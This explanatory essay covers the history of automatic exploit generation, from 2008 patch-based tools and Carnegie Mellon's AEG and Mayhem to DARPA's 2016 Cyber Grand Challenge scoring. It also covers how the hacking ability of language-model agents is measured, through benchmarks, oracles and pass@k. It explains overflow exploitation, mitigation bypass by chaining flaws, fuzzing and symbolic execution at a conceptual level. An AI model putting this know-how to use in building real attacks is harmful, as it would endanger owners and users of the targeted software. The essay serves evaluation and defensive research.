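# What automatic exploit generation teaches about measuring AI hacking

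## What an exploit is and how programs look for one

Automatic exploit generation means using programs to find mistakes in software and turn them into working attacks. Researchers built the first such programs around 2008, and in 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which machines attacked and defended software without human control. Language models now do much of this work, so AI developers and governments try to measure how well the models hack, partly to decide who should get access to them.

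A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do something its owner forbids. An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw to gain a forbidden ability, such as reading secrets or running code. It is easy to underestimate how hard it is to turn a flaw into an exploit.

### A badge printer, from flaw to code execution

Suppose a program on a server prints name badges for a conference from small files that users send it. Each file starts with a four-byte number that marks it as a badge file, followed by a badge type (visitor, staff or speaker) and a name. The program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the name. It checks that the name fits for visitors and staff, but the programmer forgot the check for speakers. A careful reader of the code could spot this flaw without running the program.

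Now someone sends a file with a speaker's name five thousand letters long. The program copies every letter, overwriting the data stored next to the name, and crashes a moment later when it tries to use that data. Nobody can get a badge until someone restarts the server. The file is a crash input, meaning that it triggers the flaw and makes the program fail but gives the attacker no control.

The attacker can go further because he chose the letters. If he works out which letter lands on which stored item, he can set that item to a value he likes. This is a primitive, a partial ability gained on the way to an exploit. If a second mistake makes the program print too many characters on some badges, the extra characters are scraps of the server's memory, and he can read memory as well as write to it. One item stored near the name is the address at which the program should continue after copying.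 *Automatic Exploit Generation*, an article by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, says the root of such attacks is that control data of this kind shares memory with ordinary data and nothing protects it from being overwritten. By replacing the address, the attacker can choose what the machine does next. If it runs his own instructions, he has code execution, the usual end point of an exploit.

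Real systems have mitigations, which are general defences that make flaws harder to exploit. One moves the program's memory to random addresses at every start, so an attacker doesn't know where to aim. Another places a secret value in front of the stored address and halts the program if that value changes. A third prevents the program from running instructions from memory meant for data. Attackers therefore often need several flaws at once. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that under address randomisation, an attacker whose flaw only lets him write to the Linux kernel doesn't know where to write. Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model tested in the paper, chained two, three and sometimes four flaws to get past such defences.

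*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides this progression into 16 checkable steps. It starts with reaching the faulty code and making it crash, continues with primitives inside and then outside the target's own protective enclosure, and ends with code execution. People with different concerns may disagree about which step first counts as an "exploit". *Automatic Exploit Generation* points out that an intelligence agency might count an information leak, and a safety board might count a crash in a critical service.

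### Finding a flaw is a different skill from exploiting it

The Carnegie Mellon team ran a crude test on 1,168 programs from a Linux distribution and got 756 crashes in 13 minutes. The crashes came from 52 distinct bugs. Five of these would let an attacker take over the program's flow of control, and the team's tool built working exploits for four of them. Counting every crash as a success would have overstated the result by a factor of more than a hundred, even before accounting for mitigations.

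Part of the gap comes from the flaws themselves, since some only write a few bytes to a useless place and may never be exploitable. Another part is skill. Someone can find the missing check in the badge program by noticing what the programmer forgot, but to exploit it they must know exactly how memory looks while the program runs, which the source code does not show. Carlini and colleagues give the clearest case. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times.

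Finding flaws and exploiting them are skills that need not improve together either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, pooled about fifteen tests in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, mostly because of its exploit development. Epoch AI was much less sure about discovery, because companies with access to the model reported far more flaws but were also spending far more on looking for them.

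### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to a 1990 program that produced streams of random characters, and describes almost every later fuzzer with one loop. The fuzzer picks a starting point, generates inputs from it, runs the target, uses an oracle to check whether anything went wrong, updates its stock of starting points, and repeats until time runs out. An oracle is the mechanism that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In early fuzzers, it only checked for a crash.

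Purely random files would almost never get past the badge printer's first check, because the opening number has about 4.3 billion possible values and the program rejects all but one. So the user supplies a seed, meaning a valid badge file, and the fuzzer makes small changes to it. Many modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep any input that reaches a new part. Changing "visitor" to "speaker" reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps that file and eventually lengthens the name enough to cause a crash. The process is fast because the fuzzer doesn't analyze what the program means. It produces a crash input, which is near the bottom of the ladder.

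Symbolic execution analyses a program with unknowns in place of inputs, then solves for inputs that reach a chosen state. Call the opening number *m*, the badge type *t* and the length of the name *n*. Each time the program makes a decision, the analysis splits in two and writes down what must be true on each side. For the path that leads to the overflow, the list reads:

*m* = the badge-file number, and *t* = speaker, and *n* > 64.

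A solver, which is a program that finds values satisfying such conditions, immediately returns an example with the right number, "speaker", and a name of 65 letters, without having to guess the four bytes. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) describes the method as reasoning about classes of inputs instead of single ones. To find an exploit rather than a crash, the analysis adds conditions that only an attack can meet, for example that the address where the program continues must point to the attacker's instructions. Any input that satisfies all the conditions is then an exploit, provided that the analysis has modelled the machine correctly.

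The number of paths is a problem because every decision can double it. Ten independent decisions in a row give 1,024 paths, and thirty give more than a billion. Loops make this worse. The badge program copies the name letter by letter and decides after each letter whether to stop, so every possible length is a separate path, and the number of paths is unlimited if the length is. The solver can also fail. *Automatic Exploit Generation* reports an experiment in which the solver received 5.6 million queries, and 99.98% of those it solved took a second or less. Yet the team's tool missed one exploitable bug among those 52 because a single redundant condition overwhelmed the solver. With that condition removed, generating the exploit took less than five seconds.

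Engineers have found ways to reduce path explosion. A common one runs the program on an ordinary input, records the conditions along that path, and then reverses one condition to get an input for a neighbouring path. Baldoni and colleagues note that the analysis can then miss errors it would otherwise have found. A later survey, *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), still describes path explosion as eased rather than solved, with the solver as the main bottleneck. It made sense to combine fuzzing with symbolic execution, because fuzzers struggle to produce the exact values some checks require and symbolic execution has too many paths to explore. The entrants in the 2016 contest were cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and often repair flaws without human help, and several of them used fuzzing as one component.

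### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line. The software around it, which supplies its tools, prompts and memory, is called the scaffold. Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold. They put the target program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. In a typical run, the model read the code for possible flaws, ran the program to check whether they were real, added debugging output where needed, and repeated. It then either reported that there was no bug or wrote a bug report with a demonstration. The researchers also had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and started separate agents on different files. A final agent filtered out trivial findings.

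On the badge printer, such an agent might notice that two badge types have a length check and the other has none, then send one long speaker name to make sure. It doesn't have to guess the opening number by luck or explore every path. It can also notice a problem that doesn't cause a crash. If the program let any visitor print a staff badge, a fuzzer watching for crashes would miss the flaw, but a reader who knew what staff badges were for would notice it. Carlini and colleagues also describe a flaw in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video library, that went unnoticed for 16 years. It appeared only when a counter reached a value that ordinary video never comes near.

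These guesses are often wrong. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of Linux code containing a flaw he already knew about. He sent the same request 100 times, with no tools or scaffold. The model found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66, and raised 28 false alarms. Heelan thinks language models are much closer to a human code auditor than to a fuzzer or a symbolic execution engine. But in a reply to a reader, he recommends treating them like fuzzing in practice, by drawing many samples and having some way to check them.

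### What a test score has to show

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "construct validity" for how strongly a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. Its review of 445 language-model benchmarks found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for testing agents. A task should be solvable only by an agent with the ability being tested, and the final check should pass only if the agent solved the task. On one airline-booking test, an agent that returned empty answers passed 38% of the tasks, because some requests were impossible by design and doing nothing counted as correct. The paper's checklist cut the overestimation of agents on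 CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, by 33 percentage points. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) states that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success on the test requires that capability.

To interpret a hacking test, readers need to know where the targets came from, what counted as success, what help and budget the attacker had, and whether anything resisted the attack.

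Targets may contain planted flaws, which the test makers put in on purpose. This is usually the case in capture the flag, a kind of hacking contest or puzzle in which obtaining a secret string proves success, and in the typical cyber range, a simulated network of several machines used to practise or test attacks. Unlike real software, these targets are guaranteed to contain a flaw that can be found. A known-flaw task instead uses a real vulnerability that has already been disclosed or patched. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that a model trained after the fix became public may score well by recalling it. Using flaws that nobody knew about avoids this problem, but testers then can't report the percentage found because they don't know how many there were.

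Whether an attempt counts as a success depends on the oracle, the check that judges it. Abdelnabi and colleagues imagine an agent that writes its own test program, makes a memory error in it, sees a crash and gets credit for a flaw in the target. A better check also runs the input on the repaired version of the target, which should not crash. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) call a vulnerability "not yet an attack", and their check requires more than a crash. The agent must retrieve a random secret that only unauthorised code can reach, and a second agent then judges whether the attack used the intended flaw.

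Benchmarks differ greatly in how much help they give the agent. ExploitBench provides the patch that fixed the flaw, and ExploitGym provides an input that crashes the program, so neither does much to measure how well agents discover flaws. Budgets are also hard to compare. Lee and Brumley cap each attempt at 300 turns because prices and server speeds differ between companies. A turn is one round of model output plus one use of a tool. They note that some models got about eight times as many turns as others under ExploitGym's two-hour limit. A turn cap treats models fairly, but a real attacker is limited by money and time. Results also depend on the scaffold. In ExploitBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached code execution on one flaw only when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line tool.

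Wang and colleagues ran their tasks with standard mitigations off and on. Success fell substantially with the mitigations on, but some attacks still worked, so the number of successes with them off should not be read as the number that would work in the field. Human defenders may also stop an attack, for example by disconnecting the badge server after seeing it crash forty times in an afternoon.

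Even a sound test becomes saturated once the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI says this can happen well below 100% if some tasks are broken, and that saturated tests are partly why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 first seemed about equal.

### One attempt or the best of several

Heelan's 8 runs in 100 can be an 8% success rate or a solved problem, depending on how one scores them. The usual notation is pass@1 for the chance that a single attempt succeeds and pass@*k* for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

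pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.08, the chance of at least one success is 57% in ten attempts and over 98% in fifty. Since nobody knows the true *p*, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates this chance from the recorded runs, as the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain at least one success. For Heelan's hundred runs and *k* = 10, the estimate is 58%.

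An average over many tasks can hide how consistent an agent is on each one. Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 50%. One always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest, so with ten attempts per task it still solves 50%. The other has an even chance on every task, so with ten attempts it can be expected to solve 99.9% at least once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) therefore also defines pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, and criticizes the many papers that report only pass@1, too often from a single run. On a set of 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the model Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% at least once in 20 tries but only 17.60% every time.

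Hacking tests differ in how many attempts they allow, so their percentages should not be compared directly. In Epoch AI's list, the UK AI Security Institute's puzzles use a single attempt, an Anthropic test on financial contracts uses the best of 8, and OpenAI's simulated networks use the best of 16.

Which number matters depends on the attack. Someone with a private copy of the badge program can fail a thousand times unseen and keep the one file that works, as long as he can tell which one it is. Against the live server, he may get only one try. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this is why buyers of real exploits care so much about stability. Repeated failure also costs money. The run in which Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost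 just under $20,000, and no one could have known beforehand which run would find the flaw.

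## The first automatic exploit generators, 2008 to 2014

One of the first exploit generators worked from flaws that software makers had already patched. When a company releases a patch, anyone can compare the old program with the new one to see what changed, which points to the flaw. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of the work of turning that comparison into an attack, and tried their method on five Microsoft patches.

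### From a patch to an attack

Programmers often fix a flaw by adding a missing check. The patched badge printer, for example, would reject a speaker's name of more than 64 letters. The new check shows where the flaw is, and an input that fails it will probably trigger the flaw in the old version. The system used an existing comparison tool to list the new checks. For each one, it computed the conditions for reaching the check and failing it, then used a solver to find an input that met them all. It then ran the old program on that input while monitoring it for unsafe behaviour.

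A small example from the paper shows why guessing inputs would not work. A program takes a 32-bit number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and sets aside that much memory. At the top of the range, the sum wraps round to almost zero, so the program sets aside far too little. Only three of the 4.3 billion possible inputs cause this. The patch adds a check that the sum is larger than the input, and a solver can directly find one of the three by looking for an input that fails the check.

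Real programs have many paths to the new check, and the team tried three ways to handle them. Following the path of one recorded run gave conditions that the solver could handle quickly, but on two of the five patches the flaw could not occur on that path. Covering all paths made the solver run out of memory on the same two patches. Combining the two methods worked for those patches. The combined method followed the recorded run as far as the faulty function and covered all paths from that point on. The table gives the fastest result for each patch.

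| Patched Windows component | Seconds to generate an input | Seconds including the comparison of versions | First effect of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library used by web pages | 5.7 | 377.6 | Browser crash |
| Web server filter | 11.6 | 28.2 | Access to protected files |
| Network group messages | 29.1 | 186.2 | Frozen system |
| Graphics engine | 10.3 | 119.3 | Crash |
| PNG image reader | 104.3 | 131.3 | Crash |

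These times cover only the new check that turned out to matter. The team assumed an attacker would work on all the new checks in parallel on many machines.

The last column depends on what "exploit" means. Brumley and colleagues used the word for any input that makes the old program break a chosen safety rule, whatever the attacker gains, because an attacker doesn't know in advance what a patch fixes, and a flaw that only leaks files will never give control of the machine. Still, three of the five initial results were only inputs that crashed the program. The team went from crashes to control of the program by repeating the attack until the memory layout happened to match. The monitor could not detect a frozen system or a leaked file, so the team checked those two results by hand.

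In *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), Errata Security objected that none of this amounted to a working exploit. The company turned patches into exploits a couple of times a month and listed five steps: find the change, find what triggers it, build a file or network packet that gets that far into the program, gain code execution, and adapt the result to different versions of the target. In its view, the paper automated only the second step, which rarely takes a person more than a couple of minutes. This slightly understates what the method did, because the recorded runs began with real web pages and packets and so covered some of the third step too. The objection is stronger on the fourth step, since Brumley and others conceded in a 2011 paper that the 2008 work had only speculated about taking full control of a machine and had not demonstrated it.

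The two sides also disagreed about the practical danger. Brumley and colleagues cited a measurement showing that Windows Update took about 24 hours to reach 80% of machines, and argued that whoever got a patch first could attack the machines still without it. Errata Security replied that for a major flaw, somebody probably had a working exploit within 24 hours anyway.

### Two conditions on one input

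In a lecture, Brumley (2011) presented the patch-based work and its successor, AEG (automatic exploit generation), as one research agenda that included formally defining "exploit". Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues set a stricter standard in *AEG* than the 2008 paper had. Their tool received a program's source code but no patch, so it had to find the flaw itself. Its output had to open a shell, a command line where the attacker can do whatever the attacked program had permission to do.

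Under their definition, an input *x* is an exploit if

*bug*(*x*) ∧ *exploit*(*x*) = true.

The first condition holds when *x* takes the program along a path to an unsafe operation, such as writing past the end of the space for a name. The second holds when the program then jumps to the attacker's instructions and those instructions are intact in memory. The 2008 definition required only the first. Here one input has to satisfy both, so the bytes that steer the program to the flaw must leave room for the attack. If the solver finds no such input for one path, the tool tries another.

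The two conditions require different information. Mistakes are easier to find in source code, but building an exploit also requires the compiled program's memory layout. For example, copying 12 bytes into a 10-byte space is an error in the source, but it is usually harmless because compilers round the space up to 16 bytes. AEG therefore looked for the flaw in the source code, ran the compiled program to get the memory layout, and combined the two sets of conditions. It then tested the solver's answer by running it to see whether a shell opened.

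To limit the number of paths, AEG added a third condition that every input had to meet from the start, for example that it had the maximum length. This loses no exploits as long as every exploit meets the condition. For a loop that copies up to 42 characters, fixing the length leaves one path instead of 42. With this condition, AEG found almost three times as many exploitable flaws within the time limit. It also gave priority to paths on which it had already found a harmless mistake, on the theory that a programmer who had made one mistake would make another.

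AEG produced 16 exploits in 14 open-source projects, including two for flaws nobody had reported. Nine took less than 20 seconds each, and the slowest took 21 minutes.

### Which programs, and with how much help

The next system, Mayhem, which later won the 2016 contest, needed only the compiled program. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) describes two improvements that made this feasible. Earlier tools either kept every path open until memory ran out or reran the program from the beginning for each path. Mayhem kept paths open while it had room and then saved some to disk. It could also analyze memory addresses that depend on the input, as when a program looks up each letter in a table to convert it to lower case. Mayhem generated exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and 7 on Windows, taking from two seconds to almost four hours. It would have missed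 12 of them without the second improvement.

The counts of 16 and 29 are not success rates, because both teams chose programs they knew to be vulnerable, mostly from public advisories, and published tables of successes only. Even AEG's two new flaws were in programs the team had picked for other, known flaws. The counts also can't be added together, because nine of AEG's 14 projects appear again in Mayhem's list.

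The tools also got more help on some programs than on others. AEG needed no hints for ten of its 16 exploits. For five, the user had to specify part of the input, such as the "@" in an email address, and for one the user supplied an almost complete web request. Only two of the exploits worked over a network, and both needed hints. Mayhem started from an input that already crashed the program in 10 of its 29 cases, including six of the seven on Windows. Those ten show that Mayhem could turn a crash into an exploit, but they are little evidence of whether it could find the flaw.

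All the results in both papers involved one of two kinds of flaw, both already old and well understood at the time. Most were overflows like the badge printer's, in the area of memory called the stack. The rest were format string errors, in which a program treats a user's text as instructions for how to print something.

Avgerinos and colleagues left two defences, randomised memory addresses and non-executable data memory, outside the scope of AEG. Mayhem's exploits relied on running instructions from data memory, which non-executable data memory blocks. The exploits in both experiments opened real shells, but on a machine with both defences working, the same inputs would often have caused only a crash.

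A count of exploits means very little unless it includes only one per flaw. Once AEG had the right conditions for exploiting a flaw, the solver could keep producing new exploits for it. In an experiment on five programs, AEG spent an hour on each and generated 7,593 different exploits, 3,265 of them for a single program.

### Every program in Debian

In *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting*, Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues (2014) dealt with the selection problem by taking every program they could extract from the main collection of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. After removing duplicates, they had 33,248 programs.

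"Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting" (2014) extended Mayhem with a way to handle many paths in one formula. One example program reads 100 characters, counts the letter B and fails if the count is exactly 75. Each character is either a B or something else, so the program has 2^100 paths. Mayhem and three other tools failed to find the bug in an hour. The new system found it in 47 seconds because it described both outcomes of each comparison in one formula instead of analyzing them separately. On a test set of 1,023 programs, the technique raised the number of bugs found from 76 to 148.

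The Debian run produced more than 2.3 million crashes. The team grouped these by the chain of function calls that led to each crash and got 11,687 distinct bugs in 4,379 programs. In 224 cases the input had overwritten the address of the next instruction, and for 152 of those the team confirmed an exploit that opened a shell. The 152 exploits cover 1.3% of the distinct bugs, and less than half a percent of all the programs tested even if each exploit belongs to a different program.

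I would not read the low percentage as a clean bill of health for Debian.

All the programs got less than 15 minutes per experiment and the same kind of input, mostly a few short arguments and a small file. About 9,500 programs made no decisions that depended on that input, so the system barely tested them.

The run was also cheap. The team estimated a cost of $0.28 per distinct crash at cloud prices, which works out at about $3,300 in total and $22 per confirmed exploit. The team filed 1,043 bug reports with Debian. None was marked as impossible to reproduce, and developers had fixed 162 of the bugs by the time of publication. Maintainers also took the opportunity to turn on modern defences in at least 29 programs.

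### What the team said it could not do

The Carnegie Mellon group's 2014 review, *Automatic Exploit Generation*, calls the problem "far from being solved" and describes the group's tools as sound but incomplete. Sound means that any flaw a tool reports as exploitable is exploitable, because the tool has produced an exploit for it. Incomplete means that the tool misses some exploitable flaws, so failing to find an exploit doesn't show that a flaw is safe. A theorem in computer science rules out a general method that is both sound and complete.

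According to the review, the tools could typically handle buffer overflows in programs the size of common Linux utilities. They could not handle flaws deep inside large programs such as Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader, which were the flaws attackers typically wanted. They also could not handle flaws that appear only after a long exchange, such as one where the attacker must log in and then send several messages. The review also lists kinds of flaw the field had yet to cover, including the use of memory that a program has already released.

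Some working exploits were useless to an attacker. The review's main example is a flaw in a small utility outside the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach. The group chose it partly because publishing the exploit would do little harm. They argue that such results still matter because a program that is out of reach on one system may be exposed on another. That is a good reason to fix the flaw, but a count that includes such programs will overstate the threat to any particular system.

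The review cites separate work that adapts exploits built for undefended systems to get past common defences. This worked for most programs with at least 20 kilobytes of code at fixed addresses, and many programs still had that much at the time.

### Why a crash is a poor starting point

Heelan, in *PhD Thesis*, objects to the basic design of these systems, including his own 2009 master's project, which used a solver to turn an input that crashed a program into an exploit. He says every exploit generator he knew of, up to and including those in the 2016 contest, worked in essentially the same two phases. They first found an input that reached a flaw, then tried to convert that input into an exploit in one step.

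Human exploit developers rarely work like this. They use the crash to understand the flaw, then usually throw most of the input away and write something new, often with several stages. Suppose the badge printer kept names on the heap, the pool of memory from which a program takes pieces as it needs them. An overlong name would spill into the next piece, whose contents would depend on the badges printed earlier. The attacker would first have to send other badges to put something useful there. A better solver wouldn't help, because the file that caused the crash contains no information about which badges to send.

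Heelan had already attacked the AEG paper in a blog post when it came out. He disputed its claims that its techniques changed what people should expect of untrained attackers and that extending them to heap overflows would be straightforward. He said that beginners in a class at the security company Immunity wrote exploits of the same quality within a couple of days, and that heap overflows required a completely different kind of search. He seems to have been right about the heap, since the 2014 review lists heap overflows on modern systems among the difficult challenges. His comparison with beginners is less convincing, because no class could have worked through 33,248 programs.

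He tried to do better in his doctoral thesis, which dealt with heap overflows in the PHP and Python interpreters, the programs that run code written in those languages. He split exploitation into phases, such as arranging memory, finding primitives and building the rest of the exploit, and used methods inspired by fuzzing for each. Fuzzing works best with a score that shows whether it is getting closer to its goal. A complete exploit either works or doesn't, so it provides no such score, but the separate phases do. When arranging memory, for example, the search can use the distance between two pieces that need to be side by side. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best attempts so far, did this far better than random search.

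Arranging memory could take much longer than the other phases, so Heelan's system, Gollum, did it last. It first assumed the layout it needed and checked whether that would allow an exploit. Only if it did would Gollum search for a real way to produce that layout. Heelan also designed templates, partly finished exploits with marked gaps, so that a person could fill in whatever the software couldn't. Templates make the tool more useful but its successes harder to count, because two finished exploits may have needed very different amounts of human work.

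Heelan tested Gollum on ten vulnerabilities in the two interpreters. He gave it the vulnerabilities at the start, so the test measured exploitation and not discovery. His research did not cover address randomisation or operating system kernels.

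## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge and its scoring

The Carnegie Mellon team had tested its tools on existing software, which had an unknown number of flaws. For its Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA paid contractors to write new programs with planted flaws. The contractors also had to supply an attack for each flaw to prove that it was exploitable, as Price, Zhivich and two other contest organisers explain in *House Rules* (2018).

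The competing cyber reasoning systems had to patch flaws as well as prove that they existed. More than 100 teams entered, and seven got through a qualifier in June 2015 to the final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 with a first prize of $2 million. Communications of the ACM put the contest's budget at $55 million. Mayhem, the exploit generator from Carnegie Mellon, won for the company ForAllSecure, although it had largely stopped competing by the halfway point.

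### Small programs on a small operating system

The qualifier gave each system 24 hours to work on 131 programs. In the final, the seven systems attacked one another over 96 rounds, which took a little over nine hours according to the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The final had 82 challenge sets, with usually fifteen in play at a time. Each set was one network service, made up of one or more programs. Every system ran on 64 servers supplied by DARPA. The servers stood on a stage with no connection to the outside, and a robot carried the data out on Blu-ray discs.

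All the programs ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system that DARPA built for the contest. Programs ask their operating system for services through system calls, and symbolic execution has to model what each call does. Linux has more than 300 of them. DECREE had seven, for things like sending data, receiving it and asking for memory, and its programs could not open files. This spared the contestants much tedious work. Many members of Team Shellphish thought DECREE's simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible (*Cyber Grand Shellphish*, 2017).

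Team Shellphish, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, built Mechanical Phish, which came third. In *Mechanical Phish* (2018), Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues compared the contest to DARPA's first race for driverless cars, which took place in a desert. The team expected the contest systems to do badly on real software, just as those cars would have done badly in a city.

The organisers also gave the systems recordings of ordinary sessions with each service, which a fuzzer can use as seeds. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, written by one of the builders of the runner-up, Xandra, reports that there could be thousands per program. Many recordings were useless without changes, because the program gave each user a new random login code that it expected back. Xandra looked for pieces of text that both sides had sent in a recorded session but that were missing from the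 program's new replies, and tried replacing them with pieces of those replies. If the program then ran code it had not reached before, Xandra kept the edited recording as a seed.

Most finalists paired a fuzzer with symbolic execution. In Mechanical Phish, an existing fuzzer called AFL did most of the searching, and symbolic execution helped it get past checks that required an exact value. When a program crashed, Mechanical Phish checked whether the crash was one of four kinds it could handle and, if so, tried known exploitation techniques on it.

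### A controlled crash or a leaked secret

In the qualifier, an input that crashed the program was enough to prove a flaw. In the final, only two kinds of proof counted, and both were harder to produce than a crash.

One was a controlled crash. The attacking system first agreed two values with the organisers' software. It then had to crash the program with one value in the register that holds the address of the next instruction and the other in a second register (registers are small stores inside a processor). The crash served as a proxy for code execution. On the badge printer, the attacking system would need to supply a speaker's name that replaces the stored address with exactly the agreed one.

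The other proof was a leaked secret. Every program had a page of memory at a known address, filled with new random contents each time the program started, and the attacking system had to obtain any four consecutive bytes from it. This represented attacks that steal data.

A controlled crash is only a primitive. It shows that the attacker can choose where the program goes next, but none of the attacker's own instructions have to run. AEG and Mayhem had to open a shell in their earlier experiments, so the contest required less in this respect, though still far more than an ordinary crash. Software could check either proof thousands of times without a human judge.

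A system could pass the check on leaks with a lucky guess. If the page had the usual 4,096 bytes, a random four-byte guess would match four consecutive bytes somewhere on it about once in a million tries. One team's system sent such guesses whenever it had nothing better to send, and one of them matched.

### Availability times security times evaluation

For each challenge set, the organisers calculated

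score = availability × security × evaluation.

Availability measured whether the patched program still worked, security measured whether it resisted attack, and evaluation measured whether the system could prove that flaws existed. Price and colleagues multiplied the terms so that nobody could win by being good at only one of them. Without the availability term, the best patch would have been a program that does nothing, because nobody can exploit it. The terms changed between the two events.

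| Term | Qualifier, 2015 | Final, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1, with the first 10% of extra time or memory free | 0 to 1, with the first 5% free, and 0 for one round after replacing a program |
| Security | 0 if the patch stopped none of the author's attacks, otherwise between 1 and 2 | 1 if any rival exploited the service that round, otherwise 2 |
| Evaluation | 2 for a working crash input, otherwise 1 | 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the system exploited |

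Availability was the lower of two figures. One reflected how many of the program author's test sessions the patched program passed, and the other reflected how much time, memory and disk space it used. Both figures fell more than proportionally as failures or resource use increased. In the qualifier, a patch that doubled a program's processor time or memory use reduced the score for that program to zero.

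Security in the qualifier was

1 + ½ (*R* + *C*),

where *R* measures how well the patch stopped the author's attacks, and *C* is 1 if it also stopped every crash input from other teams and 0 if it didn't. If *R* was zero, so was the whole term. The organisers gave the author's attacks this veto because anyone could enter online. A team could otherwise have registered fake rivals, had them submit crash inputs it already knew how to stop, and collected the points.

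In the final, the author's attacks no longer counted. The organisers expected the systems to keep replacing their programs, and thought attacks written for the originals would stop working after the first round. A system therefore lost security points only when a rival exploited its program. In the qualifier, a system that handed back the original program scored 0. In the final, it scored 2 out of a possible 4 whenever no rival could exploit that program, the same as a system that had patched it perfectly.

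Replacing a program now had disadvantages as well. The service went down for one round and scored nothing, and the other teams could download the new version and look for flaws in it. The organisers wanted to imitate real life, where downtime is expensive.

### Second for flaws found, ninth overall

The qualifier had already shown that a team could find more flaws than another and still rank below it. *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the security company Trail of Bits found flaws in 65 of the 131 programs, the second most of any team, and patched 94, but came ninth and missed the final. Shellphish reached the final after crashing only 42 programs and protecting 49.

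Trail of Bits lost because its patches were slow. The patches checked every memory access that the company's system could not prove safe, which stopped many attacks, including some on flaws the system had never found. Of the 94 patched programs, 56 still worked fully, 30 worked partly and 8 did not work at all. But the company's patches ranked last for performance among the top ten teams.

The engineers didn't know this at the time because DARPA kept its measuring tools secret so that nobody could tune a system to them. Trail of Bits had to take its own measurements, which showed that its worst patching method added 33% to processor time and 69% to memory in the median case. It therefore worked on saving memory, even though this used more processor time. The official figures for the qualifier were 76% for processor time and 28% for memory. The company had calculated an overall score of 106,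 which would have put it in second place, but its official score was 21.36.

The penalty was reasonable, since few people would install a fix that makes their software 76% slower, but it had nothing to do with finding flaws. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) reports that Deep Red, a finalist from the defence contractor Raytheon, later used an improved version of Cyberdyne to find flaws in the final.

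### One round in numbers

After the final, DARPA released the data for every round. The blogger fuzyll (2016), who had played a small part in his employer's entry before the qualifier, used the data to calculate the score that a system would have earned by doing nothing.

In the final the organisers multiplied each score by 100, so a set was worth at most 1 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 400 points per round. A system that does nothing gets 200 points for a set that nobody exploits and 100 for a set that somebody does. In round 47 there were fifteen sets in play, and the contestants exploited two of them. Doing nothing would have earned

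13 × 200 + 2 × 100 = 2,800.

Mayhem, which was already stalling, earned 2,800. Mechanical Phish earned the most, 3,301, because successful attacks raise the evaluation term. A system with perfect availability that exploited both of those sets on all six rivals, and that no rival exploited, would have earned 13 × 200 + 2 × 400 = 3,400. An attack that worked on only two of the six rivals would have raised a set's score from 200 points to about 267.

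Four of the seven systems scored below 2,800 in that round. Xandra, which finished second in the contest, had the lowest score, 2,397.

### Third prize for doing nothing

A machine that did nothing for the whole final would have scored 258,500 points. That is less than Mayhem's 270,042 and Xandra's 262,036 but more than Mechanical Phish's 254,452, so it would have taken third place and won $750,000.

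The main reason is that the contestants rarely exploited anything. Price and colleagues count 20 challenge sets, out of 82, that any system proved vulnerable. Counting each set once for every round it was in play gives 1,422 chances to exploit one, and the do-nothing total implies that some system succeeded in only 259 of them, or 18%. In the rest, an unprotected program earned as much as a well-protected one.

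The blogger acknowledged that he trusted the organisers' scores without auditing them, and that he assumed the idle machine would have suffered only attacks that worked on a real contestant in the same round. An attack that failed because every contestant had patched their programs would still have worked on a machine that never patched, so 258,500 may be too high.

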